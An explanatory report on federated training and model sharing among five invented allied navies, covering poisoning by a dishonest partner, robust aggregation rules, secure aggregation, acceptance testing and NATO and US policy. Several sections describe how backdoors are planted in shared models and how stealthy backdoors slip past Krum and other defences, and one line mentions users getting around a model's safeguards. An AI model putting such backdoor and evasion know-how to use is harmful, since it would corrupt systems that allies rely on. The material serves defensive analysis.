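In the invented five-nation system, nation A fine-tunes the base model alone, using only its own images. The other four navies also have labelled satellite images, and a model trained on all five nations' images would probably recognise more kinds of ship. Federated learning would let the five nations train one model together while each keeps its own images, but it would also let every nation change the shared weights in every round of training.

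### One round of training

Suppose the five nations choose a server in nation C to coordinate the training. The server sends the current weights, *G*, to every nation, and each nation trains its copy on its own pictures. Every training step changes the weights *W* to

*W* − *η*∇*L*(*W*),

where *L* measures the model's errors on that nation's pictures, the gradient ∇*L* is the direction in which those errors grow fastest, and *η* sets the size of the step. When nation *i* has finished with weights *W*ᵢ, it returns only the difference, its update Δᵢ = *W*ᵢ − *G*. The server combines the updates into new weights,

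*G* + *p*₁Δ₁ + *p*₂Δ₂ + … + *p*₅Δ₅,

and the next round begins. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, describe this standard method, federated averaging, in which *p*ᵢ is nation *i*'s share of all the training data. The server cannot see how many pictures a nation has, so a dishonest nation could exaggerate its share. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, a set of standard tests for attacks and defences, avoid this by giving every participant the same weight.

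Each update is as large as the model, so 50 rounds with the 1.2-gigabyte ship model would require each nation to send 60 gigabytes and receive another 60. That is far less than a 10-terabyte image archive, but more than many small collections.

### Why nations want it, and how far they have tried it

Verma, Calo and colleagues set out the military case for training a shared model without pooling data in *Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* (2019), a paper from a joint American and British defence research programme. Training data can reveal sensitive details of the equipment that collected it. The sharpness of a navy's pictures, for example, may show how good its satellites are. Slow satellite links also make data harder to share, according to *A Conceptual Architecture for Contractual Data Sharing in a Decentralised Environment* (2019), which notes that coalition partners often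 operate in different areas and so collect different data.

Few defence trials of shared training have been documented, and the best-documented one involved a single government. Three American nuclear weapons laboratories (Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore) built a prototype language model called Chandler. They first signed a memorandum on how to handle data and transfer weights, according to Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025).

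*Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) compares ways of training a model with 8 billion weights on about 2 billion tokens of public scientific papers, split three ways. Training on all the papers at one site took 45 hours. Federated training took 28 hours over eight rounds, while Sandia took 15 hours to train on its own third. The federated run may have spent some of its extra 13 hours waiting for the machines. A federated run of a 70-billion-weight model had not yet finished.

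The laboratories' main technical problems were memory and reliability. Whoever combines the updates must hold several copies of the model in memory, and one copy of the largest takes about 130 gigabytes. The software also requires the server and the participants to stay in contact the whole time, although they work for only a small part of it. The need for constant contact caused failures between supercomputers, and would cause many more with a patrol vessel. Carlson reports no test with a dishonest laboratory.

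There is less evidence from coalitions. DAIS ITA's *One Shot Federation for Coalition Model Sharing* describes a method in which each partner sends a summary of its data once, rather than in repeated rounds, and a server trains the model on artificial examples generated from the summaries. The method has only been demonstrated in a laboratory. NATO's DIANA programme selected a federated drone-imagery project from the Swedish company Scaleout (2024), which has also worked with the Swedish Air Force, according to TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*. Scaleout does not appear to have published accuracy figures or attack tests. RAND's *Bilateral AI Partnerships Alone Won't Secure Australia. Here's a Multilateral Alternative* (2026) calls federated learning underused against cross-border threats in Asia and the Pacific. There seems to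 be no public account of several nations training an operational military model this way.

### How one nation can spoil the average

Take a single weight, and suppose that nations A, B, C and D each return an update of 1 (in thousandths, say). Nation E wants to damage the model and returns −9. With equal shares, the average is

(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 9) / 5 = −1.

The weight moves as far as the four honest nations wanted, but in the opposite direction. The median, which is the middle value when the five updates are sorted, is still 1.

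*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a single participant can force any weighted average to any value. To make the plain average of *n* updates equal *U*, E sends *nU* minus the sum of the other updates. Here *n* is 5, *U* is −1 and the other updates sum to 4, so E sends 5 × (−1) − 4 = −9. E would have to know or guess what the others sent, but a rough guess is enough to do harm. Researchers call a participant that may send anything "Byzantine", after a puzzle about disloyal generals.

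### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits how far a few extreme updates can move the result. To compare the rules, suppose the honest updates differ a little, as they would in practice. A sends 0.8, B 0.9, C 1.0 and D 1.3, and E again sends −9. The average of the four honest updates is 1.0, and the average of all five is −1.

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight separately:

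*u*ₖ = median(Δ₁ₖ, Δ₂ₖ, …, Δₙₖ),

where *k* numbers the weights. Here it gives 0.9. The trimmed mean drops the *f* highest and *f* lowest values for each weight and averages the remaining *n* − 2*f*. With *f* = 1 it drops −9 and 1.3, which leaves (0.8 + 0.9 + 1.0) / 3 = 0.9.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates and keeps one of them. It gives update *i* the score

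*s*(*i*) = sum of ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖² over the *n* − *f* − 2 updates *j* closest to *i*,

where ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖² is the sum of the squared differences over all the weights. The update with the lowest score wins. With five nations and *f* = 1, each score uses the two nearest neighbours. For B this gives 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. A and C each get 0.05, D gets 0.25 and E about 194, so Krum picks B's 0.9.

Krum's guarantee holds against *f* malicious participants only if the total number of participants, *n*, is at least 2*f* + 3. Krum scores each participant's update by its distance to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours. Up to *f* of those neighbours may be malicious, so as few as *n* − 2*f* − 2 may be honest. At least one must be honest, which gives the minimum of 2*f* + 3. Five nations can therefore tolerate one attacker, and four can tolerate none.

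The limit for four applies only to the original rule. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a slightly modified Krum that, like the median, works whenever fewer than half of the participants are malicious. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that no rule works when half or more are malicious. They also prove that for every rule there are cases in which the squared error reaches, or comes arbitrarily close to, *f*/(*n* − 2*f*) times *V*, where *V* is the average squared distance of the honest updates from their own mean.

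| Nations | Attackers | Original Krum's guarantee | Smallest possible worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | No | 0.5 × *V* |
| 5 | 1 | Yes | 0.33 × *V* |
| 5 | 2 | No | 2 × *V* |
| 7 | 2 | Yes | 0.67 × *V* |

For the modified Krum with five nations and one attacker, the factor is at least 1, which is three times the minimum. The increase is worse with a second attacker. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example in which three honest updates of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 have a mean of 0.1. Two attackers send −4 and −2, which makes the median of all five updates −0.1, so the model moves in the wrong direction even though most participants are honest.

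### Honest nations with unusual data

Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee assumes that all honest participants draw their data from the same source, which is not true of five navies that watch different coasts. Suppose D's update of 1.3 comes from the wooden fishing boats along its shore. The trimmed mean drops it, Krum gives it the worst score of any honest nation, and the median would not change if D sent 5 instead. The shared model would learn little about D's fishing boats, although they may be the reason D joined.

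Something similar happens with real hospitals, which also form small groups with very different data. Malkani ran 54,214 training runs with data from groups of four or six hospitals or regions, making each member the attacker in turn (*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, 2026). Most of the robust rules discounted whichever member sent the most unusual updates. In the heart-disease group, that was the smallest member, Switzerland, which had 6% of the data. In the other two groups, the rules tended to discount larger members.

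Giving members influence in proportion to their data creates a different danger, because one member may hold more than half of it. In the skin-disease group, one centre held 53.4% of the training images. A weighted median sorts the members' values and takes the one at which the running total of their data shares passes one half, so that centre alone determined the result, and the rule failed when that centre attacked.

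Malkani also trained each model without the attacker, to separate the harm done by the attack from the loss of the attacker's honest data. When the largest skin-disease centre attacked under rules that counted members equally, the missing data lowered accuracy by 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points, and the attack itself by only 2.3 to 3.8. Under rules that depended on each member's share of the data, the attack lowered accuracy by 16.1 to 25.1 points. Counting members equally is therefore safer for a coalition, but no rule can replace the images lost when a large partner turns hostile.

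### Attacks that stay within normal variation

*ProDiGy* (2025) points out that malicious updates become harder to tell from honest ones as the participants' data diverge. Backdoors are well suited to hiding this way because they leave ordinary results almost unchanged. If E's update happens to look the most typical of the five, Krum will adopt it in full.

Dao and colleagues measured how often a backdoor worked under different rules. Attackers controlled 10% of the participants in these image-recognition tests. They sent either modest updates over many rounds or greatly enlarged updates in a single round.

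| Rule | Backdoor success, many rounds | Backdoor success, single round | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 58.2% | 99.4% | 74.8% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% | 54.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% | 70.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% | 68.2% |
| Average with a limit on each update's size | 48.9% | 0.0% | 73.3% |

No rule in the table works well against both versions of the attack. The median and the trimmed mean did nothing to stop the patient attacker, and the median also lowered accuracy by more than 20 points when there was no attack. A stronger attack, which tailored its trigger to the model, succeeded 100% of the time against all five rules.

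*Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) tested Krum with one attacker among ten participants. Krum held an ordinary backdoor to 3% success, but a backdoor that stayed within normal variation succeeded every time. Accuracy on harmless pictures was 47.9% with Krum and 62.1% with averaging. The participants had similar data, so five different navies would be harder to protect.

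Much of this loss comes from Krum using only one update per round. Multi-Krum averages several of the updates with the lowest scores. In *Bypassing Krum* (2026), an ordinary backdoor had a 5.4% success rate under Multi-Krum, with 94.4% model accuracy, compared with 7.9% and 84.0% under Krum. But an attack designed for these two rules soon reached a high success rate against both.

Chen and colleagues argue that such experiments often overstate the danger, because they found many attacks unstable under realistic conditions. In a typical phone network, the server picks 10% of the devices at random for each round, so a particular device has a one in 100,000 chance of taking part in five rounds in a row. This is a fair criticism of research on phones, but it gives little reassurance to a coalition of five nations, where every nation would normally take part in every round and one hostile member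 is 20% of the total.

### Secrecy against inspection

Someone who sees a model update can sometimes reconstruct the pictures used to compute it, even though the update doesn't contain them. Suppose a very simple model multiplies each pixel *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the results with a constant *b*. After one picture, the gradient for *w*ᵢ is *e* × *x*ᵢ and the gradient for *b* is *e*, where *e* depends on the model's error. Anyone who sees both gradients can divide the first by the second to recover the pixel. For example, if the gradients are −0.10, −0.45 and −0.20 for three weights and −0.5 for the constant, the pixels were 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4.

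A real update combines thousands of pictures over many steps, which makes reconstructing them much harder but not impossible. Nation C might also use its server to learn something useful without recovering a whole picture, such as whether Nation A's training data included a certain port.

Secure aggregation hides each nation's update from the server. In a simplified version, A and B secretly agree on a random number, 37, which A adds to its update and B subtracts from its own. B and C do the same with 12, C and D with 50, D and E with 8, and E and A with 21. In the attack described earlier, A, B, C and D each have an update of 1 and E has −9.

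| Nation | True update | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 + 37 − 21 = 17 |
| B | 1 | 1 − 37 + 12 = −24 |
| C | 1 | 1 − 12 + 50 = 39 |
| D | 1 | 1 − 50 + 8 = −41 |
| E | −9 | −9 − 8 + 21 = 4 |

The masks cancel in the total, which is −5 with or without them, so the server can still compute the average of −1. But it can no longer find the attacker. The received number closest to zero is E's, and the median of the five received numbers is 4, which doesn't reflect the real updates. Krum also fails, because it compares individual updates and the masks hide them. Dao and colleagues state that their defences assume a trustworthy server that can read every update.

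Combining updates into a total also hides each one less well among five nations than among thousands of phones. If four nations collude, they can subtract their own updates from the total to recover the fifth's. Even without collusion, each nation can subtract its own update to find the sum of the other four.

Of the 14 federated-learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list, seven support secure aggregation and three support a robust aggregation rule such as Krum. Only two offer both protections, and users may not be able to run them together.

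### Proofs, protected hardware and noise

One proposed defence is for each nation to supply a zero-knowledge proof that its hidden update stays within agreed limits. If no nation may move a weight by more than 2, E cannot send −9, and the lowest average it can cause is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 2) / 5 = 0.4. The weight still moves in the right direction, but less than half as far as it should.

In the last row of Dao and colleagues' results, the server limited each update's size directly, which suggests how much such proofs could achieve. The limit stopped the single enlarged attack and lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points, but the patient backdoor still succeeded 48.9% of the time. A proof of size would hardly do better, and every nation would have to produce one for 300 million hidden numbers in each round. Protocols such as *PriRoAgg* (2024) aim to combine robust rules with as little leakage as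 possible.

The nations can also combine their updates inside protected hardware. Each nation uses remote attestation to check that C's server is running a program all five have inspected, and encrypts its update for that program. The program can read every update and apply Krum or the median, while C's staff see only the result. This takes little computing. Five updates of the ship model take up 6 gigabytes, and in Dao and colleagues' tests Krum took 0.44 seconds per round, compared with 0.35 for averaging. But C's government has physical access to the server and could read the updates with the kind of memory attack that Chuang and colleagues demonstrated. Only one of the 14 platforms, Huawei's, lists protected hardware. A backdoor that gets past Krum on an ordinary server will also get past it in protected hardware.

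Differential privacy protects the pictures by adding random noise to the updates. It guarantees that including or leaving out any one picture changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^ε (many versions allow a tiny extra probability of failure). With ε = 0.1 the factor is 1.11, so an observer learns almost nothing about that picture. But for 100 pictures the factor can reach *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. The guarantee may therefore hide a single picture of a port without hiding that A has been photographing the port all year.

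Noise affects small coalitions more because averaging over fewer participants cancels less of it. If each participant adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.03 for 1,000 phones but 0.45 for five nations. Noise also makes an attacker's updates harder to distinguish from honest ones. If it raises the spread *V* of the honest updates from 0.04 to 0.24, the smallest worst-case squared error for five nations with one attacker rises from 0.013 to 0.08.

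A coalition could also give the server some pictures that everyone trusts. Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, use such data to judge the participants and need only an honest server and one honest participant. Dao and colleagues object that a server with clean data contradicts the privacy that federated learning promises. This objection is weaker for navies, which could assemble a set of unclassified pictures. Testing on that set would expose an update that damages the model generally, but not a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the pictures. The server would also again have to see each update.

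Of these options, protected hardware with Multi-Krum and a limit on update size seems the most practical for five nations. It would stop crude sabotage and prevent C's ordinary staff from seeing the updates. A careful partner could still plant a backdoor, so the nations would have to inspect the finished model.

### When to exchange finished models instead

Nations that can share their pictures have little reason to accept these risks. Janes reported that Australia, Britain and the United States shared both data and models in a 2023 trial with drones and ground vehicles, and updated the models in flight to recognise new targets. In June, Stars and Stripes (2026) described Finnish, Lithuanian and Italian forces using a new American data network for NATO's eastern flank. Ukraine's defence ministry has chosen a middle course, letting partners train models on millions of labelled battlefield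 images through its own platform without direct access to the sensitive databases, according to LB.ua's *Міністр оборони* (2026). Everyone must trust the platform's owner, but only one party handles the training.

If the images must stay in the country that holds them, exchanging finished models is usually safer than training one together when there are fewer than five nations, when one nation holds more than half of the data, or when their coasts differ greatly. It is also the better choice if ships must take part over unreliable links, or if the nations cannot agree on who may see the updates. Fifty rounds of joint training among five nations produce 250 updates, and each is an opportunity for tampering. Exchanging finished models involves only five files, which the partners can test without time pressure and reject individually. Finished weights can also leak training data, but a nation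 can check for this once, before it releases them.

Verma and colleagues suggest that a partner should accept a model or dataset only if it is both good enough and useful enough. For pooled data, they suggest accepting if the number of correctly labelled examples increases. If D has 10,000 pictures with 2% wrong labels, it has 9,800 correctly labelled ones. A pool of 30,000 with 10% wrong labels has 27,000, so D gains despite the lower quality. The rule assumes that errors are few and partly accidental, and it would not protect D from a deliberate trigger.

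If the nations keep five separate models, the models can vote on each picture. If E has planted a backdoor in its own model, the other four outvote it, and an analyst can see and understand the disagreement, which would be impossible with two conflicting updates of 300 million numbers each. However, every picture has to be run through all five models, each model has learned from less data, and the majority can still outvote D's model about D's own fishing boats.

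*Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise for participants with different data: they train most of the model together using a robust rule, but each keeps its own final layer. D's final layer could then learn D's boats without D having to outvote anyone, though E could still poison the shared part. The five navies already get much of this benefit from their adapters, which they exchange as finished files. They would gain most from federated learning if none of them had enough pictures to train a useful model alone. They could first try it on unclassified images, with one nation playing the attacker.

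## Accepting a partner's model when its weights and data are secret

Nations that exchange finished models still have to decide whether to rely on each other's. In a conference speech in May 2026, Major General Paul Lynch, a British Royal Marine who directs NATO's intelligence policy, imagined a commander receiving contradictory reports from two allies' models. Each ally had trained its model on its own satellite pictures, with its own labelling conventions and priorities. According to Breaking Defense, Lynch asked which report the commander should use, "on what basis, with what confidence".

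A commander who knew both models' error rates could work out an answer. Suppose that one in five ships in an area is a warship, which makes the odds 1 to 4. One model reports "warship" for 90% of warships and 10% of other ships, so its report multiplies the odds by 9. The other reports "civilian" for 30% of warships and 95% of other ships, so its report multiplies them by 0.30/0.95, or 0.316. Together they give

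1/4 × 9 × 0.316 = 0.71,

which is a 42% chance that the ship is a warship. The calculation assumes that the models make independent mistakes. If both nations fine-tuned the same base model, they may not, so the commander also needs to know the models' lineage.

Besides standards for training and documenting models, Lynch proposed agreed rules on how nations label a report with the model behind it and how much confidence each use requires. He also wants common interfaces, so that a new partner can join without custom engineering. Military Times' *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (2026) reported that he called for "one common AI model", but Breaking Defense quotes him as asking for "common AI model documentation". A single model would end contradictory reports, while common documentation would help a commander choose between them. Breaking Defense's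 direct quotation is probably more accurate, and it fits the rest of his speech better.

### What blocks inspection

The most obvious barrier is classification, since both nation A's images and its weights could reveal secrets. NATO's members have 32 national classification systems, and Lynch said that even commercial satellite data mostly enters the alliance through "exceptions and workarounds". On 25 November 2026 Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads NATO's modernisation command, told reporters that the alliance already has the technology but cannot share classified data on a large scale. Adevărul's *NATO mizează pe inteligența artificială pentru a conecta sistemele de armament* reports that he suggested using AI to mask sensitive details, so that allies send only what an operation needs. Masking might work for intelligence reports, but nation D could hardly judge how A trained its model from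 images with the important details removed.

Export controls can prevent an owner from sharing even when it is willing to. Britain and France gave Ukraine Storm Shadow cruise missiles, but Ukraine could not at first use them against targets inside Russia. According to ECFR, the United States had to approve such strikes because the mission-planning software and data fell under ITAR, the US arms export rules. A partner's model could raise the same problem if any of its software or data came from the United States.

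Suppliers also keep commercial secrets, and some don't have the information to share. A company that resells someone else's model, for example, may never have received its training records. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), Pentagon contract guidance from October 2026 acknowledges that what a contractor can disclose about a language model depends on the contractor's place in the supply chain and relationship with the developer.

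Each ally writes its own rules on AI. Some already use AI to analyse satellite images, while others are still settling basic questions about its use. If each pair of allies negotiated its own agreement on exchanging models, NATO would need 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 agreements.

### Five ways to accept a model

A supplier's declaration is the easiest evidence to get. In a directive on supply-chain security, NATO (2017) asks companies that sell it communication and information systems for a signed statement about their own practices, and provides a template. The statement shows who is responsible if something goes wrong, but not whether its claims are true. It is more useful if it includes facts that somebody can check later, such as the hash of the training images.

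The receiver can instead test the model on its own problems and secret data, without needing to see how the owner trained it. In early 2026 the Pentagon and the office that coordinates America's intelligence agencies asked industry for a system to run such tests on any contractor's model. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*, the project is called Mystic Depot and needs tests that developers cannot easily game, covering unclassified, secret and top secret work. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*, notes that the system must also simulate failing networks and attack the model with hostile prompts.

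A joint laboratory could hold both sides' secrets and release only the results. ECFR proposes a similar independent multinational authority to certify and distribute military software. Its example is the Linux Foundation, which maintains the core of a free operating system that many companies adapt. A shared laboratory would need to run only five tests, compared with 20 if each of the five nations tested the other four's adapters. But it would hold all five nations' secrets in one building, and the nations would have to agree on its location and staff.

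Inspectors from D could also visit A's premises, read the training records and examine some of the images. Of the five options, only this one gives outsiders a chance of finding a dishonest labeller's work directly, though the chance may be small. If the labeller has altered 10 of 100,000 labels, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including one. Because A controls the building, it could show the inspectors a different archive from the one it used for training. They could detect this if A had declared the hash of its archive before training and D could confirm that the model was trained on those images, but confirming that is difficult without repeating the training.

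Under mutual recognition, D accepts the decision of A's accreditation authority without repeating its work. NATO's standard on Mutual Acceptance of Government Quality Assurance, cited in an NCIA procurement document (2023), is a precedent. A comparable agreement for models would help small countries that have no testing staff. But it would be only as reliable as the weakest authority in it, and it would not protect D if A's government had ordered the tampering.

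| Method | What it proves | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier declaration | Who made which claims | Very little | False claims |
| Test on the receiver's secret data | How the model performs on those data | Trusted labels and skilled staff | Backdoors whose triggers are not in the data |
| Joint laboratory | The same, for several nations at once | Secrets gathered in one place | The same, and dishonest laboratory staff |
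| Inspection on the owner's premises | What the records and sampled images show | Clearances, travel, and secrets exposed to visitors | Anything the owner hides |
| Mutual recognition | That the partner's authority approved the model | Years of negotiation | Whatever that authority did not check |

### Nation A's model in nation D's laboratory

In the invented five-nation system, suppose A lends D its fine-tuned model for two weeks, on condition that the file stays on one computer without a network connection. The two nations first agree that, to pass, the model must correctly label at least 92% of all pictures, 90% of frigates, 90% of minelayers and 85% of wooden fishing boats. D checks that the file's hash matches the one A signed, 7c1e, then runs the model on 4,000 secret pictures whose labels its analysts have verified.

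The model disagrees with the analysts on 360 pictures. In 160 of these, the cause is that A counts armed coastguard ships as warships and D counts them as patrol vessels. A table that translates A's labels into D's removes these cases and leaves 200 real errors.

| Ship type | Pictures | Errors | Correct | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frigates | 400 | 12 | 97% | 90% |
| Minelayers | 40 | 0 | 100% | 90% |
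| Wooden fishing boats | 300 | 90 | 70% | 85% |
| Other ships | 3,260 | 98 | 97% | None |
| All | 4,000 | 200 | 95% | 92% |

With 300 pictures of fishing boats, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so the model clearly fails on them. The perfect score for minelayers is less certain, because a model that got 7% of minelayers wrong would still have about a 5% chance of getting 40 in a row right. D therefore accepts the model for frigates and minelayers, and will rely on its own adapter for fishing boats once it has tested the adapter too.

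D tells A which types failed but does not send the pictures. A still learns from this that D photographs small wooden boats. If D reports its results every month, A's engineers may start adjusting the model to suit D's test, and the score will then rise faster than the model's real ability. D can guard against this by keeping half of its pictures for later tests.

The loan also gives D the full-precision weights it needs to repeat the contractor's rounding. D should run the 4,000 pictures through the compressed file too, because its ships use that version. D might still want to search the weights for a backdoor and visit A.

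### What American law now requires

Several recent American rules could produce the kind of evidence Lynch wants, although Congress wrote them for the Pentagon, not for allies. The main ones are in the annual defence authorisation act for 2026, which took effect on 18 December 2025.

| Section | Requirement | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | A policy on AI cybersecurity for the whole department, and a report to Congress on current practice | Policy by 16 June 2026, report by 31 August 2026 | Neither appears to be public |
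| 1513 | A security framework for AI contractors, followed by contract rules | Progress update by 16 June 2026; no date for the framework | The framework does not appear to be public |
| 1533 | A team that writes a standard method for assessing models, and assessments of all major AI systems | Team by 1 June 2026, method by 1 June 2027, assessments by 1 January 2028 | The method and assessments are not yet due |

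The missing documents may exist but be unpublished, because the law requires the Pentagon to report to congressional committees, not to the public. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (US Congress, 2025) requires a policy covering tampering, model theft, malicious code in model files and supply-chain attacks. The report must also assess the risk from models made in "foreign countries of concern". In August, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the report as still to come.

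*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (US Congress, 2025) has the widest reach. It covers weights, training data and the software used to test a model, and it applies to anyone who develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI for the Pentagon under "a contract or other agreement". It does not specify whether this includes an allied government that supplies a model. Its framework is also supposed to build on CMMC, a programme that certifies contractors' cybersecurity, but the Pentagon suspended that programme's next phase on 13 July. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that in September officials were still reviewing industry's suggestions for reform.

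*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (US Congress, 2025) comes closest to acceptance testing. It requires a standard assessment method that includes performance standards, testing procedures and documentation of how developers made each model. The method must also explain how the Pentagon can use assessments by other American agencies. The section has no matching provision for allies' assessments, so a test by nation D would have no defined status with the Pentagon.

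Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the compulsory assessments cover only systems with at least 500 users a year. A powerful model used by 40 intelligence analysts might therefore be exempt. They also doubt that a method due 18 months after the law passed can keep up with developers who release new models several times a year. They give the June deadline for setting up the team but do not report whether the Pentagon met it.

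The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the office in charge of the team had filled only three of its 10 positions for responsible AI by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

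The department's leaders have also put speed first. According to the War Department, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a team in January 2026 that could waive any requirement not set by law, and he listed testing and authority to operate among the barriers to remove. Kraus (2026) concludes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that the Pentagon may apply section 1533 less cautiously than its text suggests. He sees more agreement on cybersecurity, where Congress and the Pentagon both want AI that is hard to steal or sabotage.

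Since 8 September, Pentagon software teams have had to record the models, versions and main datasets they use to generate or test software. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) quotes a comparison of this record with a software bill of materials. A Senate bill introduced in October would require companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more to report who can access their models' weights, certify every 90 days that this information is still correct, and report serious incidents such as stolen weights within 72 hours, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The bill is not law. If it passed, the reports would go to the Pentagon, and an ally using the same model would still have to ask for them.

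### NATO accreditation and European rules

Under NATO's own accreditation system, a declassified directive makes the accreditation authority responsible for periodic inspections and for discussing which remaining risks are acceptable. If the operating environment changes, the authority can grant a limited approval, which must describe the change and have an end date. The Council of the EU has similar rules for its classified information, under which a temporary approval lasts at most a year and the authority should normally repeat the whole process every three years.

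The five-nation system releases ten deployable versions a month, so it would go through 360 in the three years before the authority had to review it again. Unless the authority approves a procedure for checking updates, it will be approving a system whose most important component will soon be different. A good procedure would use the signed records, tests and attestation reports for each version, and a version would go back to the authority only when one of them failed.

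NATO has been slower to set standards for the models themselves. In February 2023 its Data and AI Review Board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI, which was due by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). NATO does not appear to have announced that the standard is complete, though it published a framework for data quality in August 2025.

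More recently, NATO has tested whether AI could make some standards unnecessary. Shephard Media's *NATO looks for answers to overcome standards hurdles and improve procurement* describes an October 2026 demonstration in which officials tried using AI to connect command systems that do not share a common format. If this works, it could save years of negotiating formats. It would not help Lynch's commander much, because translating two contradictory reports into the same format does not show which one is right.

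The European Union's AI Act is little help here, because it exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *Cybersecurity Standards According to NATO Requirements*, from the Lithuanian university MRU, explains that products with both civilian and military uses must meet both sets of requirements. For example, a company that sells the same ship recogniser to ports and navies must meet EU rules for the civilian version and obtain NATO accreditation for the military one. A navy might be able to reuse some of the civilian paperwork, but that would not describe nation A's later changes to the model.

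### The dispute over American models

In June 2026 allied governments saw that a partner's AI can become unavailable with little warning. Anthropic, an American AI company, had just released Fable 5, a general-purpose model, and Mythos 5, a more restricted model with strong hacking abilities. After a report that users could get around Fable's safeguards, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to block foreign nationals. It gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026). On 12 June Anthropic switched off both models for customers worldwide, as Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) reported.

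After the US order, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access while some American companies kept an earlier version of Mythos (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). Two weeks after the order, the US Commerce Department allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). It lifted the controls on 30 June but kept the power to withdraw access, according to an Axios story carried by Ya Libnan (2026, *Trump puts allies on notice*).

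The controls ended after 18 days, a week before the NATO summit in Ankara, but the argument continued. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Politico report that the question of which allies get the most advanced AI gave President Trump unusual leverage at the summit. The American government defends restricting access by arguing that the models can find and exploit security flaws better than most human specialists, so granting access carelessly could arm an attacker.

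The order worked because customers reach Anthropic's models over the internet, on servers Anthropic controls. It could have stopped an assistant that reads reports through an American online service, but it would not have stopped the five nations' ship model, whose files are already on their own computers.

### Three policies

Allies are now weighing three broad policies, and each has a serious case.

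A single shared platform should give allies the best picture of the battlefield. ECFR explains that Link 16, NATO's standard for exchanging battlefield data, carries mostly processed results because computers in the 1990s could not handle the raw data. A radar discards echoes it cannot identify and shares only confirmed targets. Suppose an echo has a 10% chance of being real, and each of three radars has independent evidence that multiplies the odds by 4. One radar's evidence raises the chance to 31% (odds of 4 to 9), so the radar discards the echo. Pooling the evidence from all three raises it to 88% (odds of 64 to 9), and the target appears. Ukraine's Delta system combines data from all the country's armed services in this way, and in NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* the allies agreed to develop a shared "transatlantic warfighting cloud". A shared platform such as the Maven Smart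 System also lets its operator correct a faulty model for everyone on the same day. But whoever controls the platform can make everyone's results wrong or unavailable just as quickly.

The case for national or European systems is that an ally may refuse to help when it matters most. Besides the Storm Shadow restrictions, ECFR points to March 2025, when the United States temporarily suspended intelligence and military assistance to Ukraine. A contract cannot rule this out, because a government can override its companies' promises. IBTimes UK's *Why OpenAI And Anthropic Have Suddenly Become NATO's Most Powerful New Weapons* presents the partnership between Germany's Helsing and France's Mistral as one alternative, and the European Commission has proposed a law to protect the EU's access to important AI. But independence is expensive and hard to achieve fully. European models still run mostly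 on American chips, and a German navy that buys from a French company still depends on an ally, though a different one. ECFR prefers a shared system with source code open to every participating government, and recommends a separate European one only if the United States refuses.

Lynch's proposals fit a policy of separate systems with common standards of evidence. Each nation keeps its models and secrets, but supplies the same kinds of documents, error rates and test results in a common format. This suits an alliance that cannot order its members to open their archives, and NATO has taken this approach before with air defence and data formats. Separate models also limit the damage from a backdoor, and a disagreement between them can expose one. However, documents can be false, and standards take years to develop, as the unfinished certification standard shows. Small countries would also need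 people who can tell good evidence from bad.

Common evidence standards seem the best place for the five nations to start, because the other two policies also need them. A shared platform needs criteria for admitting models, and a European system would still use models from several countries. But the standards would not give the five nations a better combined picture or protect them if a foreign company switched off a service.

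### Whether an ally can be a threat

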